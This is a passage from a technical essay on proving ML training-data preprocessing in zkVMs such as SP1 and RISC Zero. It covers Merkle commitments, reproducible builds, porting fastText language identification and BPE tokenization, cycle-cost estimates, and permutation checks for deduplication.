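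The leaf must also cover any metadata that a later stage uses. Near-duplicate removal in Dolma 3 keeps the most recently crawled copy, so if the crawl date were outside the leaf, the host could change the date to choose which copy survived. Akgül and colleagues hash each training example together with its source, its licence and a digest of its preprocessing.

If the guest joins the fields without marking where each one ends, the address "example.com/a" followed by the text "bc" has the same digest as "example.com/ab" followed by "c". Storing the length of each field prevents this. Leaves and inner nodes also need different prefixes, because otherwise someone could present the 64 bytes hC | hD as a document. The final output needs a label too, such as the name of the corpus and the stage. In an audit of ethrex, LambdaClass's Ethereum software, Least Authority found that a guest's output digest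 had no such label, so someone could reuse it in a different context.

### Which hash to use

SP1's proof system uses the hash Poseidon2, which is built from additions and multiplications in a finite field. Its constraints are much simpler than those of SHA-256, whose XOR operations are awkward to prove. Akgül and colleagues choose a hash of this kind for their training proofs to avoid splitting numbers into bits.

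But their proofs use custom circuits, and the advantage may disappear in a zkVM. If a guest computes Poseidon2 in ordinary RISC-V instructions, each field multiplication becomes several instructions, and the prover incurs the full overhead on all of them. The hash that takes less work to prove is usually the one with a precompile. RISC Zero's *FAQ* describes a precompile for SHA-256, and zkSecurity's audit of OpenVM 2.0 covers circuits for the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256, and modified hash libraries that use those circuits.

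SHA-256 is also more compatible. Anyone can compute it with standard tools, and the roots stay useful if the developer moves to another zkVM. Poseidon2 has several variants and takes field elements as input, so text has to be repacked first. The field in the current SP1 has 2,130,706,433 elements, so four bytes of text do not always fit into one element. Everyone who recomputes the root has to follow the same packing rule.

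A developer might want both a SHA-256 root for outsiders and a Poseidon2 root for a custom circuit later in the pipeline. They would then need to prove that the two roots commit to the same corpus, a step that is easy to forget.

### Two commitments that need not agree

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, has this gap. In its main example, a bank suspects that a company trained a credit-scoring model on stolen customer records. An auditor wants to know whether the company computed the training steps correctly on its committed data, and which records in that data belong to the bank.

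The training check reads the data table one column at a time, while the search for the bank's records needs a key for each row. The company therefore publishes two sets of commitments before training, one by column and one by row. The protocol does not ensure that both sets describe the same table. A dishonest company could commit by column to a table D1 that contains the stolen records, and by row to a table D2 that contains none. The training check would pass on D1, the search would find nothing in D2, and the auditor would report a clean result.

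Sharma acknowledges that the security theorem assumes the trainer builds both sets from one dataset, which the thesis calls the Consistent DataCommitment assumption. The theorem therefore does not cover a trainer who builds them from different datasets. In the thesis's experiments, the protocol found every one of the bank's records, but the commitments were built honestly, so the experiments could not expose this problem.

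The proposed fix is to open both sets of commitments at the same random entry of the table. Read literally, this would be a weak test. The largest table in the experiments had 5,888 entries (256 records with 23 features each), so a company that changed one entry would almost always go undetected. The test becomes strong if the two sets are compared as polynomials at a random point from the whole field, which has about 2^255 elements, because two different tables would then almost never match.

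A zkVM allows a simpler solution. One guest can read each document once, pass the same bytes to both hash functions and output both roots. The prover has to prove both hash computations, but nobody has to assume that the roots commit to the same text. The guest should also use the text it hashes to compute anything else the developer publishes about the corpus, such as a document count or a total for each language.

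### Chaining the stages

In a chain of per-stage proofs, each output root serves as the next input root. A final guest could join three stages as follows:

```
verify(h1, [c1, R0, R1])     exact deduplication
verify(h2, [c2, R1, R2])     near-duplicate removal
verify(h3, [c3, R2, R3])     tokenization
output h1, h2, h3, c1, c2, c3, R0, R3
```

R1 and R2 each appear twice, which links the stages. The guest outputs the identifiers so the auditor can see which programs ran. If the host could choose them secretly, the developer could put any program in the middle. An auditor willing to check three proofs can skip the final guest and compare the roots directly.

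A RISC Zero guest checks another program's proof by calling a function with that program's identifier and expected output. RISC Zero's *Proof Composition* explains that this call only adds an assumption to the new proof, and the proof remains conditional until a later recursion step resolves that assumption. Similarly, according to Succinct, a final SP1 proof made in "Core" mode leaves the inner proofs unchecked, so the auditor has to know which mode the developer used.

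A chain also breaks if anything changes between stages, including the order of the documents. Dolma 3 divides its corpus one way to remove near-duplicates and another way to remove repeated passages. Regrouping changes the root even if every document stays the same, so it needs its own proof that the output contains the same documents as the input. Mixing has several sources, so its statement needs a list of input roots instead of a single R_in.

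### Fixing model files, word lists and seeds

Much of the pipeline's behaviour depends on files that are not code, such as the language classifier, the blocklist and the tokenizer's vocabulary. Small files can go into the compiled program, where h covers them, but then changing any of them changes the program identifier. Larger files belong in the configuration. The developer lists the digest of each file in a manifest, along with the thresholds and the encoding rules, and c is the digest of the manifest. The guest must hash each file it loads and compare the result with the manifest, because the host could otherwise supply a different classifier. Akgül and colleagues' manifest also includes the digests of the preprocessing code and the policy for random seeds.

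Seeds need more care than the other settings, since a developer can try many of them and keep the one it likes. Suppose a rule keeps a random tenth of the pages, and the developer wants to keep three particular pages. About one seed in 1,000 keeps all three, and trying seeds outside the proof takes very little computing. Committing to the seed in c does not help if the developer has already searched. Deriving the seed from R_in does not help much either, because swapping two documents changes the root and so gives the developer another seed to try.

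A better source is a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers on a schedule. The developer first commits to R_in and the manifest, then takes the next number from the beacon, as the rule in the manifest requires. That number becomes another public value in the statement.

### When to publish

The developer should publish R_in when it finishes collecting data, h and c before the processing run, and R_out before training starts. In Sharma's protocol, the trainer posts its commitments to a public ledger before the first training step, so it cannot choose the data after seeing how the model behaves. Akgül and colleagues suggest a notary could record the commitments before training. Either method gives the auditor a date that does not depend on the developer's word.

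Without a date, the proof loses much of its value. A developer facing a lawsuit could delete the plaintiff's articles from a copy of its crawl and run the same pipeline on what remained. The resulting proof would be valid and every digest would match, even though the model was trained on different data.

The developer only has to publish the digests early. Computing them takes little more work than reading the corpus once, and the compute-intensive proving can wait for months if the developer keeps the data and the exact software. If the developer fixes a bug in the meantime, it can publish a new h next to the old one, and the auditor can ask what changed.

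### From source code to program identifier

An auditor can't tell what a program does from h alone, but a reproducible build lets them check that h matches the published source code. Dangerzone's *Reproducing the reproducible images* (2026) quotes the Reproducible Builds project's definition, under which a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy. The auditor therefore compiles the published source and checks that it gives the same h.

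Ordinary compilation often fails this test because file paths, library versions or compilers differ between machines. Succinct's *Compiling Programs* warns that SP1's normal build command may not give a reproducible binary. It tells developers to build inside Docker, which packages a program with its environment, and to specify the exact SP1 version. RISC Zero offers a similar tool. RISC Zero identifies a program by a Merkle root of the memory after the program loads, so timestamps and debugging information in the compiled file do not affect the identifier.

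Docker does not guarantee reproducible builds. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) rebuilt Docker images from public projects and found that few were identical by default. A hardened setup raised the share by roughly 18.6%, but most images still differed. The study compared images, whereas the auditor only needs to reproduce the guest binary. The lesson is to download the developer's compiler image by its digest instead of rebuilding it from a recipe, and to lock the version of every library.

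The auditor also has to compile the code in the public repository. *Attestable builds* (2025) cites the attack on XZ, a widely used compression tool, in which the release archive contained a malicious file that was missing from the repository. As an alternative to reproducible builds, the paper proposes compiling inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that can sign a statement about the code it ran. The auditor then relies on the hardware maker instead of repeating the build.

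The identifier depends on both the source and the zkVM. *Native proof verification*, a proposal for Ethereum, notes that each combination of source and zkVM has its own program hash. A developer who proves the same filter in SP1 and RISC Zero must publish both identifiers, and the auditor must rebuild both.

### If the source stays secret

With h alone, an auditor can conclude that the same program processed every shard and that it did not change between two dates. This helps catch an outdated version used on part of the corpus, but the auditor still does not know what the program does. The guest could ignore the blocklist and copy its input. It could also hash the input to produce R_in, then read an unrelated corpus from the host and hash that to produce R_out.

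Lighter, a cryptocurrency exchange built on Ethereum, shows why it matters that circuit source code is published. L2BEAT describes one set of Lighter's custom circuits as proving withdrawals in an emergency mode. According to Live Bitcoin News' *L2BEAT Just Removed a Major Trust Risk From This Ethereum L2*, the source for that set was unavailable in April 2026, so outsiders could not confirm what the deployed verifier would accept. After Lighter released the source, L2BEAT rebuilt the circuits and found that they matched the deployed verifier.

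A developer that will not publish its code could let an independent reviewer read it under a confidentiality agreement, rebuild it and vouch for h. The developer could also add a public guest that checks the secret filter's output. This guest would read the corpus committed to by R_out and confirm that no document has an address on the blocklist and that every document also appears under R_in. The auditor would not need to know how the filter worked. This works for blocklists, length limits and exact duplicates, but no simple check can confirm that a secret quality filter kept the right pages.

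### What a valid proof leaves open

Even with public source and early commitments, a developer can leave data out of R_in. For example, it might commit to its web crawl but not to a folder of pirated books. The guest cannot detect the omission because it receives only what the host provides. Baird describes the same limit for blockchain guests, which cannot verify that a block hash is genuine, so the guest has to output the hash for the verifier to compare with the real chain. Similarly, an auditor can check public data by downloading a random selection of Common Crawl files, extracting the text with the declared tool and confirming that the documents appear under R_in. For licensed data, the supplier could sign a digest of what it delivered. Finding the hidden folder takes other evidence, such as purchase records and storage logs.

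An engineer could also add the folder back to the training files after the guest has computed R_out. The proof would still be valid because it covers only the steps up to R_out. Ruling this out requires a proof of training that starts from R_out or, failing that, training logs that an auditor can compare with R_out. Proofs of training are still small in scale. Sharma extrapolates that each training step of a simple regression on 30,000 records would take about six minutes to prove.

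A declared rule can have a loophole. Suppose the blocklist contains "example.com" and the code compares complete host names. Pages from "news.example.com" then pass, although the developer can truthfully say that it applied the blocklist to every page. Succinct says that an SP1 proof shows that the compiled program ran correctly, not that the program does what its developer intended. The auditor can look for loopholes by reading the source and by running the guest on made-up pages that it should reject. These runs don't require proofs, so testing thousands of pages takes little computation.

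Finally, a filter can run exactly as written and still filter badly. For example, a classifier for personal information might detect American phone numbers but miss Indian ones. To catch such errors, the auditor needs to look at documents. If the guest outputs the number of leaves, the auditor can pick 300 positions at random, and the developer must open those documents with their Merkle paths. If none of them contains personal information, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the documents in the output do. To find good pages that the filter discarded, the auditor must also draw a sample from R_in and run the filter on it.

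## Porting code, and proving language identification and tokenization

Many preprocessing pipelines are collections of Python scripts that a framework such as Spark distributes over hundreds of machines. A zkVM cannot run these scripts directly because Python needs an interpreter, which is itself a large program. If a developer compiled the interpreter as the guest, the prover would have to prove every instruction the interpreter executed to run a script.

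The practical course is to rewrite the text-processing code in a compiled language, preferably Rust. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (Gassmann, Chaliasos et al., 2025) used only three programs from a standard C and C++ benchmark suite, partly because zkVM support for those languages is still limited. fastText, the classifier in Dolma 3's language filter, is written in C++, so a developer may find it easier to rewrite its prediction step in Rust than to compile the original for a zkVM. Spark's own work, such as assigning files to machines and restarting failed jobs, can stay outside the proof.

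The old Python pipeline can also keep producing the corpus, because the proof concerns bytes, but the guest must produce exactly the same output. Even one different byte in one document changes R_out.

### What the guest has to do without

The guest runs on one simple processor core. The prover can use GPUs, but the guest cannot call one. RISC Zero's machine also has no parallel threads and no vector instructions, which ordinary processors use to handle many numbers at once. RISC Zero's *Guest Optimization Guide* warns that locks and asynchronous code can only slow a guest down.

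Memory is tighter than on a server, and programs may not be able to reclaim it after use. According to Succinct's *Execution Only*, SP1 by default allocates memory by moving a pointer forward, and some programs run out. A filter that allocates a new 50-kilobyte working space for each document will use up 2 gigabytes after 40,000 documents. Reusing one buffer avoids the problem. A 2-gigabyte limit is realistic for older, 32-bit versions of SP1, whose highest valid address was 2,013,265,920 according to Succinct's *RV32IM Deviations*. That is one less than the BabyBear prime, presumably so that every address would fit in one field element.

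Text also tends to start at addresses that aren't multiples of four. In RISC Zero's benchmark, reading a four-byte number from such an address took 12 cycles, compared with 1 cycle from a multiple of four. A guest that compares strings four bytes at a time should therefore align them to four-byte boundaries first.

The biggest obstacle to porting ordinary code is that a zkVM has no operating system. Programs normally use system calls to get memory, files, the time and random numbers from the operating system. Most zkVM teams deal with this by modifying the standard library of each language they support, and they have to redo the work as the language changes.

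In *ZeroOS*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose answering the system calls instead. When a program requests a large block of memory, the C library executes a special instruction that would normally pass control to Linux. ZeroOS, a small library inside the guest, catches this instruction and handles the request itself. Developers can use a standard compiler and the unmodified C library musl, and each zkVM team has to write only one start-up function. Developers then get security fixes to Rust or musl without waiting for a zkVM team to copy them across. According to *Rust compiler changes by zkvm projects*, RISC Zero already avoids much of that delay because the Rust project has adopted its changes.

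ZeroOS's first release covers 20 system calls, and half are placeholders. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that the most popular 1% of programs in a typical Debian Linux distribution need 40. ZeroOS runs a single process, and its threads take turns rather than running at the same time, which is enough for a program that uses Rust's threading library to compile and finish. Programs can print messages, but the release has no file system, so code that opens a vocabulary file has to get the file from the host some other way. The paper has no performance evaluation, so it is unclear how many cycles ZeroOS adds.

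Placeholder functions can be worse than missing ones, because the program keeps running. In ZeroOS the clock always reads zero, so a filter with a one-second limit on matching each page would never time out, and its output could differ from the original pipeline's without any error message. Similarly, RISC Zero's version of Rust returns "operation successful" when a program requests a description of the last error.

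### Getting the same bytes every time

An ordinary pipeline can give slightly different output on each run, and nobody minds. A guest has to match the published root.

Hash maps are a common cause of output that changes between runs. A hash map orders its items by a hash of each key, and Rust mixes random numbers into that hash so that attackers cannot choose keys that slow the program down. If a pipeline groups pages by website in a hash map and then writes the groups out, the documents come out in a different order each time. SP1's developers have changed the function that supplies these random numbers, so the order may differ even between two zkVMs. The safe fix is to sort before writing or to use a B-tree map, which keeps its keys in order. RISC Zero also recommends B-tree maps for speed.

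Threads cause the same problem, because a parallel pipeline often writes documents in the order that threads finish them. They can also change the results of arithmetic. In 32-bit floating point, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 evaluated from left to right is 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. A parallel sum that adds numbers in the order they arrive can therefore differ in its last digits from run to run.

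Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, gains new characters in most releases. A rule that drops pages with too few letters can give different results under two versions, because the older one does not include some letters. Regular expressions, the search patterns that many filters use, also depend on the Unicode version, and their behavior varies between libraries. For example, the pattern that GPT-2's tokenizer uses to split text looks ahead to the next character, which Rust's main regular-expression library does not support. The developer has to find another library or rewrite the pattern, then show that the results match.

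Randomness must be handled differently, because a guest that requests random numbers from the host lets the developer choose them. Zou and colleagues suggest deriving random numbers and the time from public inputs, as the beacon rule in the previous section would do.

The best test is to run the original pipeline and the guest on the same few million documents and compare digests, which requires no proofs. The sample should include plenty of non-English text, where most of these differences will show up.

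### Compiling for a prover instead of a processor

Once the port is correct, the developer will want it to use fewer cycles. Compilers optimize programs using rules of thumb based on real processors. To measure how well these rules carry over to zkVMs, Gassmann and colleagues ran 58 programs on RISC Zero and SP1 under 71 compiler profiles: 64 individual optimizations, six standard settings and one with no optimization.

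On average, the standard optimization settings cut proving time by 55.5% on RISC Zero and 51.1% on SP1, and the usual highest setting, -O3, did best. Without optimization, proving would take about twice as long. The most useful single optimization was inlining, which copies a short function into the places that call it. Alone, it cut proving time by 22.4% on both systems.

Some other compiler optimizations make proving slower. Division is slow on a real processor, so compilers often replace it with a series of shifts and additions. In one test this made the program 3.5 times as fast on an ordinary x86 processor but made proving 40% slower on RISC Zero, where a division takes two cycles and an addition takes one. Compilers also remove branches, the points where a program chooses between two paths, because processors lose time when they mispredict the path. A zkVM doesn't predict branches,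 so removing them avoids no such delay. In a small function that computes absolute values, removing the branch made the x86 version 2.2 times as fast but lengthened proving by 18.1% on RISC Zero and 7% on SP1.

Every instruction takes nearly the same time to prove in a zkVM, so the way to reduce proving time is to execute fewer instructions. Across different builds of the same program, the number of instructions executed had an average correlation with proving time of 0.95 on RISC Zero and 0.90 on SP1. These results support using cycle counts to compare two versions of a filter, but they are weaker evidence for comparing two unrelated programs.

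Paging is the one large exception in RISC Zero. The zkVM divides memory into 1-kilobyte pages, and the first time a guest accesses a page in a segment, it has to check that page against a Merkle root, which takes 1,130 cycles on average. Loop-invariant code motion, an optimization that moves repeated calculations out of loops, increased paging so much that one program took 2.7 times as long to prove.

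Gassmann and colleagues also used a search program to try many combinations of settings for each benchmark. For a set of large numerical programs, the best combinations beat -O3 by about 17% in proving time, and one program became more than twice as fast. For cryptographic programs, the gain was 3.5% on RISC Zero and 6.8% on SP1. One combination cut a program's cycle count by 59% because of a bug in SP1. The guest stopped partway through, but the zkVM still produced a proof that passed verification. Succinct has fixed the bug, but a preprocessing developer who sees a sudden large saving should still check the output.

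None of the benchmarks was a text pipeline. The closest was a regular-expression matcher, and the study's improved compiler settings made its proof 27.3% slower on SP1 because the run split into 20 segments instead of 16. The study also used older versions, SP1 4.1.4 and RISC Zero 1.2.4. SP1 has since moved to 64-bit words, which should stop 64-bit numbers from taking up two registers each and spilling into memory, one problem the study describes.

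### How a fastText classifier decides on a language

Language identification is a good first step to prove because it treats each document separately and the classifier is small. fastText's published language identification model distinguishes 176 languages. It uses fragments of words, since letter combinations such as "th" or "sch" are strong clues to a text's language.

The program first splits the text into words and marks the ends of each one, so "the" becomes "<the>". It then lists the character n-grams, meaning every run of n neighbouring characters. For lengths two to four these are:

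```
<t   th   he   e>
<th  the  he>
<the the>
```

fastText assigns each n-gram a row in a large table of numbers. Giving every possible n-gram its own row would take too much space, so fastText hashes the n-gram to a whole number, divides by the number of available rows, say two million, and uses the remainder as the row number. Different n-grams sometimes share a row, but training still works. Common words also have their own rows.

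Each row holds a vector, which is a short list of numbers. The program averages the vectors for all the fragments in the document to get one vector for the whole document.

Suppose that the vectors have only two numbers, that the average is (0.4, −0.2), and that there are two languages. English has the weights (3, 1) and French has (−1, 2). To get a language's score, the program multiplies the entries in pairs and adds the results:

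```
English:   3 × 0.4  +  1 × (−0.2)  =   1.0
French:   −1 × 0.4  +  2 × (−0.2)  =  −0.8
```

It then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. English gets 2.72 / (2.72 + 0.45), or about 0.86. A pipeline that keeps pages with an English probability of at least 0.5 would keep this one.

The hash is easy to get wrong in a port. In C, whether a `char` is signed (−128 to 127) or unsigned (0 to 255) depends on the platform. It is normally signed on x86 processors and unsigned on RISC-V. According to a comment in fastText's source code, the released models depend on the signed version. A port that uses unsigned characters would work on plain English letters, whose codes are all below 128, but would look up the wrong rows for "é" or Cyrillic text.

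### Counting cycles for one document

A 3,000-character document could contain 500 five-letter words, each followed by a space. With its end markers, each word has 15 n-grams, for a total of 7,500. Rows for whole words bring the total to about 8,000. fastText's published model has 16 numbers per row, so the program does 128,000 additions to build the average. Scoring 176 languages then takes 2,816 multiplications (176 × 16), each followed by an addition.

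fastText does this arithmetic in floating point, which stores a number as a sign, a run of digits and an exponent. RISC Zero and SP1 have no floating-point instructions, so the guest has to imitate each operation with many integer instructions. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimate about 1,000 cycles for one multiply-accumulate, a multiplication followed by an addition. RISC Zero gives 60 to 140 cycles for a single floating-point operation, which would make 120 to 280 for the pair. The estimate of 1,000 therefore looks pessimistic for this job, especially as nearly all the work is addition.

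A developer can avoid the problem by multiplying every entry in the model by 65,536 and rounding to a whole number, so that the additions become integer additions. The table's estimates use three cycles for each addition (a load, an add and a share of the loop) and eight for each multiply-accumulate, because the products need more than 32 bits. Hashing takes about six cycles per byte.

| Step | Floating point at 1,000 cycles | Floating point at RISC Zero's rates | Integers |
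|---|---|---|---|
| Hash the fragments | 0.15 million | 0.15 million | 0.15 million |
| Add up 8,000 rows | 128 million | 7.7–17.9 million | 0.38 million |
| Score 176 languages | 2.8 million | 0.3–0.8 million | 0.02 million |
| Total | 131 million | 8.2–18.9 million | 0.55 million |

On these assumptions, using integers cuts the cycle count by a factor of 15 to 34 at RISC Zero's rates and about 240 at the higher estimate. Hashing the document for the Merkle tree adds only about 3,300 cycles because of the SHA-256 precompile. The table excludes the final conversion to probabilities, which takes 176 exponentials.

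The gap is even larger in specialised proof systems for neural networks. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* compares the two kinds of arithmetic for one layer block of a 14-billion-parameter language model processing one token.

*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports an estimated proving time of 33.87 hours with floating-point arithmetic and a measured time of 95.46 seconds with integer arithmetic, which is nearly 1,300 times faster.

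Looking up the rows may take more cycles than the arithmetic. Two million rows of 16 four-byte numbers take up 128 megabytes, or 125,000 of RISC Zero's pages. Hashing scatters the n-grams across these pages, so if a document uses 3,000 different rows, nearly every row will be on its own page. Loading those pages takes at least 3.3 million cycles, six times as many as the integer arithmetic. Other documents in the same segment can reuse the pages, but the next segment has to load them again. fastText's compressed language model needs far less loading because it is under a megabyte and fits on about 900 pages, though the guest has to do some extra work to unpack each row.

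The guest must also check that it has the declared model. Hashing the model's 128 megabytes takes about 136 million cycles per run, as much as classifying 250 documents. On RISC Zero, the developer can avoid this hashing by compiling the model into the guest. The program identifier then covers the model, and the zkVM checks only the pages the guest uses.

### Borderline pages

Rounding the model changes the scores slightly. Suppose the numbers in the average are between −1 and 1 and the weights are between −5 and 5. Rounding to the nearest 1/65,536 changes each number by at most 0.0000076. A score that sums 16 products can then be wrong by about 0.0007, and a probability by less than 0.0004.

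For nearly all pages this makes no difference. But the original model might give a page a 0.5002 probability of being English while the integer model gives it 0.4999, and the filter would then drop it. If this happened to one page in a million, a filter that read 100 billion pages would make 100,000 different decisions. Every batch containing one of those pages would have the wrong root.

The cleanest solution is to use the integer model in the real pipeline too, so that the integer rule is the declared rule and there is no discrepancy to reconcile. The developer should still measure its accuracy, because an auditor will want to know whether the change affected some languages more than others.

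A developer who has already filtered the corpus in floating point can't do that, but the guest could compute the integer score first and repeat the calculation in emulated floating point only when that score is within 0.0004 of the threshold. Even if 1% of pages needed the second calculation, it would add only 80,000 to 190,000 cycles per page on average at RISC Zero's rates. This works only if the guest rounds exactly as the original program did. Some processors combine a multiplication and an addition and round once instead of twice, so the developer would have to know how the original compiler arranged the sums. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would instead add floating-point precompiles to the zkVM.

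### Byte-pair encoding

Byte-pair encoding, the most common tokenization method, uses no floating point. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) defines it by a base alphabet, such as the 256 possible bytes, and an ordered list of merges. Each merge joins two neighbouring pieces into a longer one. Because the order is fixed, every text has exactly one correct tokenization.

As *Two Counterexamples to Tokenization and the Noiseless Channel* (2024) describes the procedure, the tokenizer takes one word at a time, splits it into characters, and applies the first merge wherever it fits, then the second, and so on to the end of the list. Here is the word "stones" with a list of five merges:

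```
start                    s t o n e s
1   s  + t    = st       st o n e s
2   o  + n    = on       st on e s
3   e  + s    = es       st on es
4   on + e    = one      no match
5   st + one  = stone    no match
```

The resulting tokens are "st", "on" and "es". The singular "stone" would have become a single token, but in the plural, merge 3 joins the "e" to the "s" before merge 4 can use it.

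Real lists are much longer. GPT-2's has 50,000 merges, so a program looks up each neighbouring pair in a table to find its place in the list, rather than trying every merge on every word. It applies the earliest merge, looks up the new pairs this creates, and repeats. For "stones" that takes nine lookups. If a lookup takes about 50 cycles and the rest of the work on a word takes 150, a word takes 600 cycles and the 500-word document takes 300,000, which is already fewer than language identification takes.

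### Why decoding is not enough

Checking that tokens spell the original text does not prove that the tokenization is correct. The check is quick because the host does the tokenization and supplies the tokens as a hint, so the guest only has to join them and compare the result with the text.

The tokens "stone" and "s" also spell "stones", and so do the six separate letters. With the ten pieces in this small vocabulary, eleven sequences spell the word, and only one of them is correct. A 500-word document has an enormous number of possible sequences.

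A dishonest developer could exploit this by spelling a source out letter by letter, which would inflate its token count and make its share of the training mix look larger than it was. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) studies a commercial version of the problem, where the same text can have different prices because customers pay by the token. The model would also learn from different data. *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (2024) uses the term "invalid encodings" for sequences that the tokenizer never produces, and shows that an ideal model trained on correct tokens assigns them zero probability.

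The guest therefore has to check that the tokens are the ones the merges would produce. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, it can join the two and run the merges on the result. If it gets the same two tokens back, the pair is correct. For "st", "on", "es", the guest runs the merges on "ston" and gets "st", "on", then on "ones" and gets "on", "es", so the sequence passes. For "stone", "s", it runs them on "stones" and gets three tokens, so the sequence fails.

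Checking pairs is enough, provided that running the merges on each vocabulary token alone reproduces that token. If the true tokenization of a word merged across a boundary between hinted tokens, some merge would be the first to do so. Before that merge, none would have crossed any such boundary, so the pieces on either side would be the same as if only those two tokens were present. The same merge would therefore have happened when that pair was tested, and the pair would have failed.

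The guest can store each pair that passes and skip it next time. Text with spaces allows a larger saving, because most words occur many times. The guest tokenizes each distinct word once and stores the result in a table. For every word in a document, the host supplies its position in the table as a hint, and the guest only compares the letters. If a batch of 1,000 documents has 500,000 words, of which 40,000 are distinct, and a comparison takes 60 cycles, the total is about 54,000 cycles per document, compared with 300,000 for rerunning the merges every time. The table helps much less with Chinese and Japanese, because they have few spaces and GPT-2's splitting rule can treat a whole run of characters as one word. The pair check is better for those languages.

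With either method, the guest must apply the declared splitting pattern itself or check the host's split. If the host could split "stones" after "stone" unchecked, then "stone", "s" would be the correct tokens for the two pieces. Differences between Unicode and regular-expression versions can affect this step. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (2023) examines how the results of the two most popular tokenizer libraries, SentencePiece and HuggingFace, relate. The relationship depends on how the merge rules were built, so a port should follow the library that the developer used.

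A proof system could in theory replace these checks with a finite-state machine, which reads its input from left to right and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. *Finitely Verifiable Segmentation* (2026) proves that byte-pair encoding has such a verifier, but the machines grow quickly. One construction exceeds 5,000 states within two merges. A more compact one handles dictionaries of slightly more than 64 merges, far short of GPT-2's 50,000. The paper also gives a case where adding merges changes the tokens for an input of just two bytes. A table of tokenized words is therefore unsafe to reuse after a tokenizer upgrade, even if the new version only adds merges.

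### Splitting the corpus into batches

Language identification and tokenization process each document independently, so the developer can split the corpus into batches and prove them on separate machines in any order. Each batch produces its own input and output roots, which the final guest from the previous section joins. Steps that compare documents, such as deduplication, are harder to split.

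Every run repeats the fixed work, such as the 136 million cycles for hashing the full language model, so larger batches reduce the cycles per document. Hashing adds 136,000 cycles per document in a batch of 1,000, about a quarter of the cycles needed to classify a document with integer arithmetic, but only 13,600 in a batch of 10,000. However, the larger batch takes more than five billion cycles, uses more memory, and loses more work if the run fails partway.

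Before the prover can start on a segment, the executor has to run the guest up to that point. Shukla's test program ran 30 to 40 times slower in OpenVM's interpreter than directly on a laptop, not counting proving. The interpreter reads each RISC-V instruction, decodes it and jumps to the code that carries it out, so a single addition takes a dozen or more steps on the real processor.

More GPUs do not speed up execution. In the unoptimized programs that Gassmann and colleagues ran, execution on RISC Zero took 4.5 seconds on average, and proving on one GPU took 60.9 seconds. For SP1, the averages were 1.7 and 8.9 seconds. If proving sped up in proportion to the number of GPUs, about 14 GPUs on RISC Zero, or six on SP1, would prove segments as fast as the executor could supply them, and any additional GPUs would be idle.

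This is a hard limit for a single urgent proof. A corpus split into thousands of batches avoids it because many executors can run at once, but all the processor time must still be paid for. At the speed of Shukla's interpreter, a filtering job that normally takes 10,000 processor-hours would take 300,000 to 400,000 for execution alone.

zkVM developers have started to replace interpreters with recompilers, which translate the whole guest into code for the host's own processor before running it. OpenVM 2.1 Preview turns the guest into C and compiles that. Sun (2026), in *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs*, reports that the average time to prove an Ethereum block on 16 GPUs fell from 3.9 to 2.4 seconds, and credits most of the gain to the new way of executing programs. The preview also supports 64-bit RISC-V, which would let a guest hold larger tables. Sun advises against using it in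 production yet. *ZK-Tracer* goes further and designs a dedicated chip for producing execution traces, with SP1 as the baseline, but its results come from design and simulation tools, so a developer cannot buy one.

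## Proving deduplication and data mixing

A developer can prove tokenization in independent batches, but not deduplication, because whether to keep a page depends on whether a copy exists anywhere else in the corpus. If each of a thousand batches contains the same news report once, each will correctly keep it, so all thousand proofs could be valid even though the finished corpus contains a thousand copies.

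Documents depend on one another more loosely in data mixing than in deduplication. The number of times a page appears in the final mix depends on the target for its source and on how its quality score ranks against those of other pages on the same topic.

Proofs of both steps rely heavily on sorted lists that the host supplies as hints.

### Finding exact copies

Exact deduplication compares digests, but it can't use the leaf digests in the Merkle tree because a leaf also covers the crawl date and web address, which usually differ between copies. The developer can instead hash the text by itself and build the leaf from that digest and the metadata. The deduplication guest then reads only the leaf contents, which fill a few 64-byte blocks, instead of the page's full text, which averages 59 blocks.

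The host supplies the text digests in sorted order. The guest has to confirm that the sorted list is a permutation of the original, meaning that it has the same entries the same number of times. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) does this with two products. If the original digests are a1 to an, the sorted ones are b1 to bn, and z is a random number, the check is:

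```
(z − a1)(z − a2) … (z − an)  =  (z − b1)(z − b2) … (z − bn)
```

The order of the factors does not affect a product, so a sorted list of the same hashes always passes. For example, take the hashes 7, 3, 9, 3 and 5 in a field of 101 elements, with z = 20. The sorted list is 3, 3, 5, 7, 9, but a dishonest host might supply 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 to hide the duplicate.

```
original   13 · 17 · 11 · 17 · 15  =  619,905   remainder 68 after dividing by 101
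sorted     17 · 17 · 15 · 13 · 11  =  619,905   remainder 68
altered    17 · 16 · 15 · 13 · 11  =  583,440   remainder 64
```

The altered list fails. It would have passed only if z had been 3, 5, 7 or 9, a chance of 4 in 101. In general, the chance that a false list passes is at most the length of the list divided by the size of the field. Dolma 3 has 38.7 billion documents at this point, more than the two billion elements of a 31-bit field, so the guest has to draw z from a larger field. With 2^124 elements, the chance is below 2 in 10^27.

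The guest must derive z by hashing both lists, as in the Fiat–Shamir transformation, so that the host cannot choose a false list to fit z. After the permutation check, the guest checks that the list is sorted and keeps an entry only if it differs from the one before it. In the example, it keeps 3, 5, 7 and 9.

A 256-bit digest does not fit in one field element, and each record also needs the document's position, so each record has several parts. *VerfGraph* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles records with several parts by multiplying each part by its own random number and adding the results. Two different records then almost never give the same total.

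Ma and colleagues designed their system for queries on graph databases, but their proof for counting repeated values does most of what exact deduplication needs. It uses the same kind of fractions as the memory argument. The prover supplies each distinct value with its count, and for the five hashes the check is:

```
1/(β+7) + 1/(β+3) + 1/(β+9) + 1/(β+3) + 1/(β+5)
    =  2/(β+3) + 1/(β+5) + 1/(β+7) + 1/(β+9)
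```

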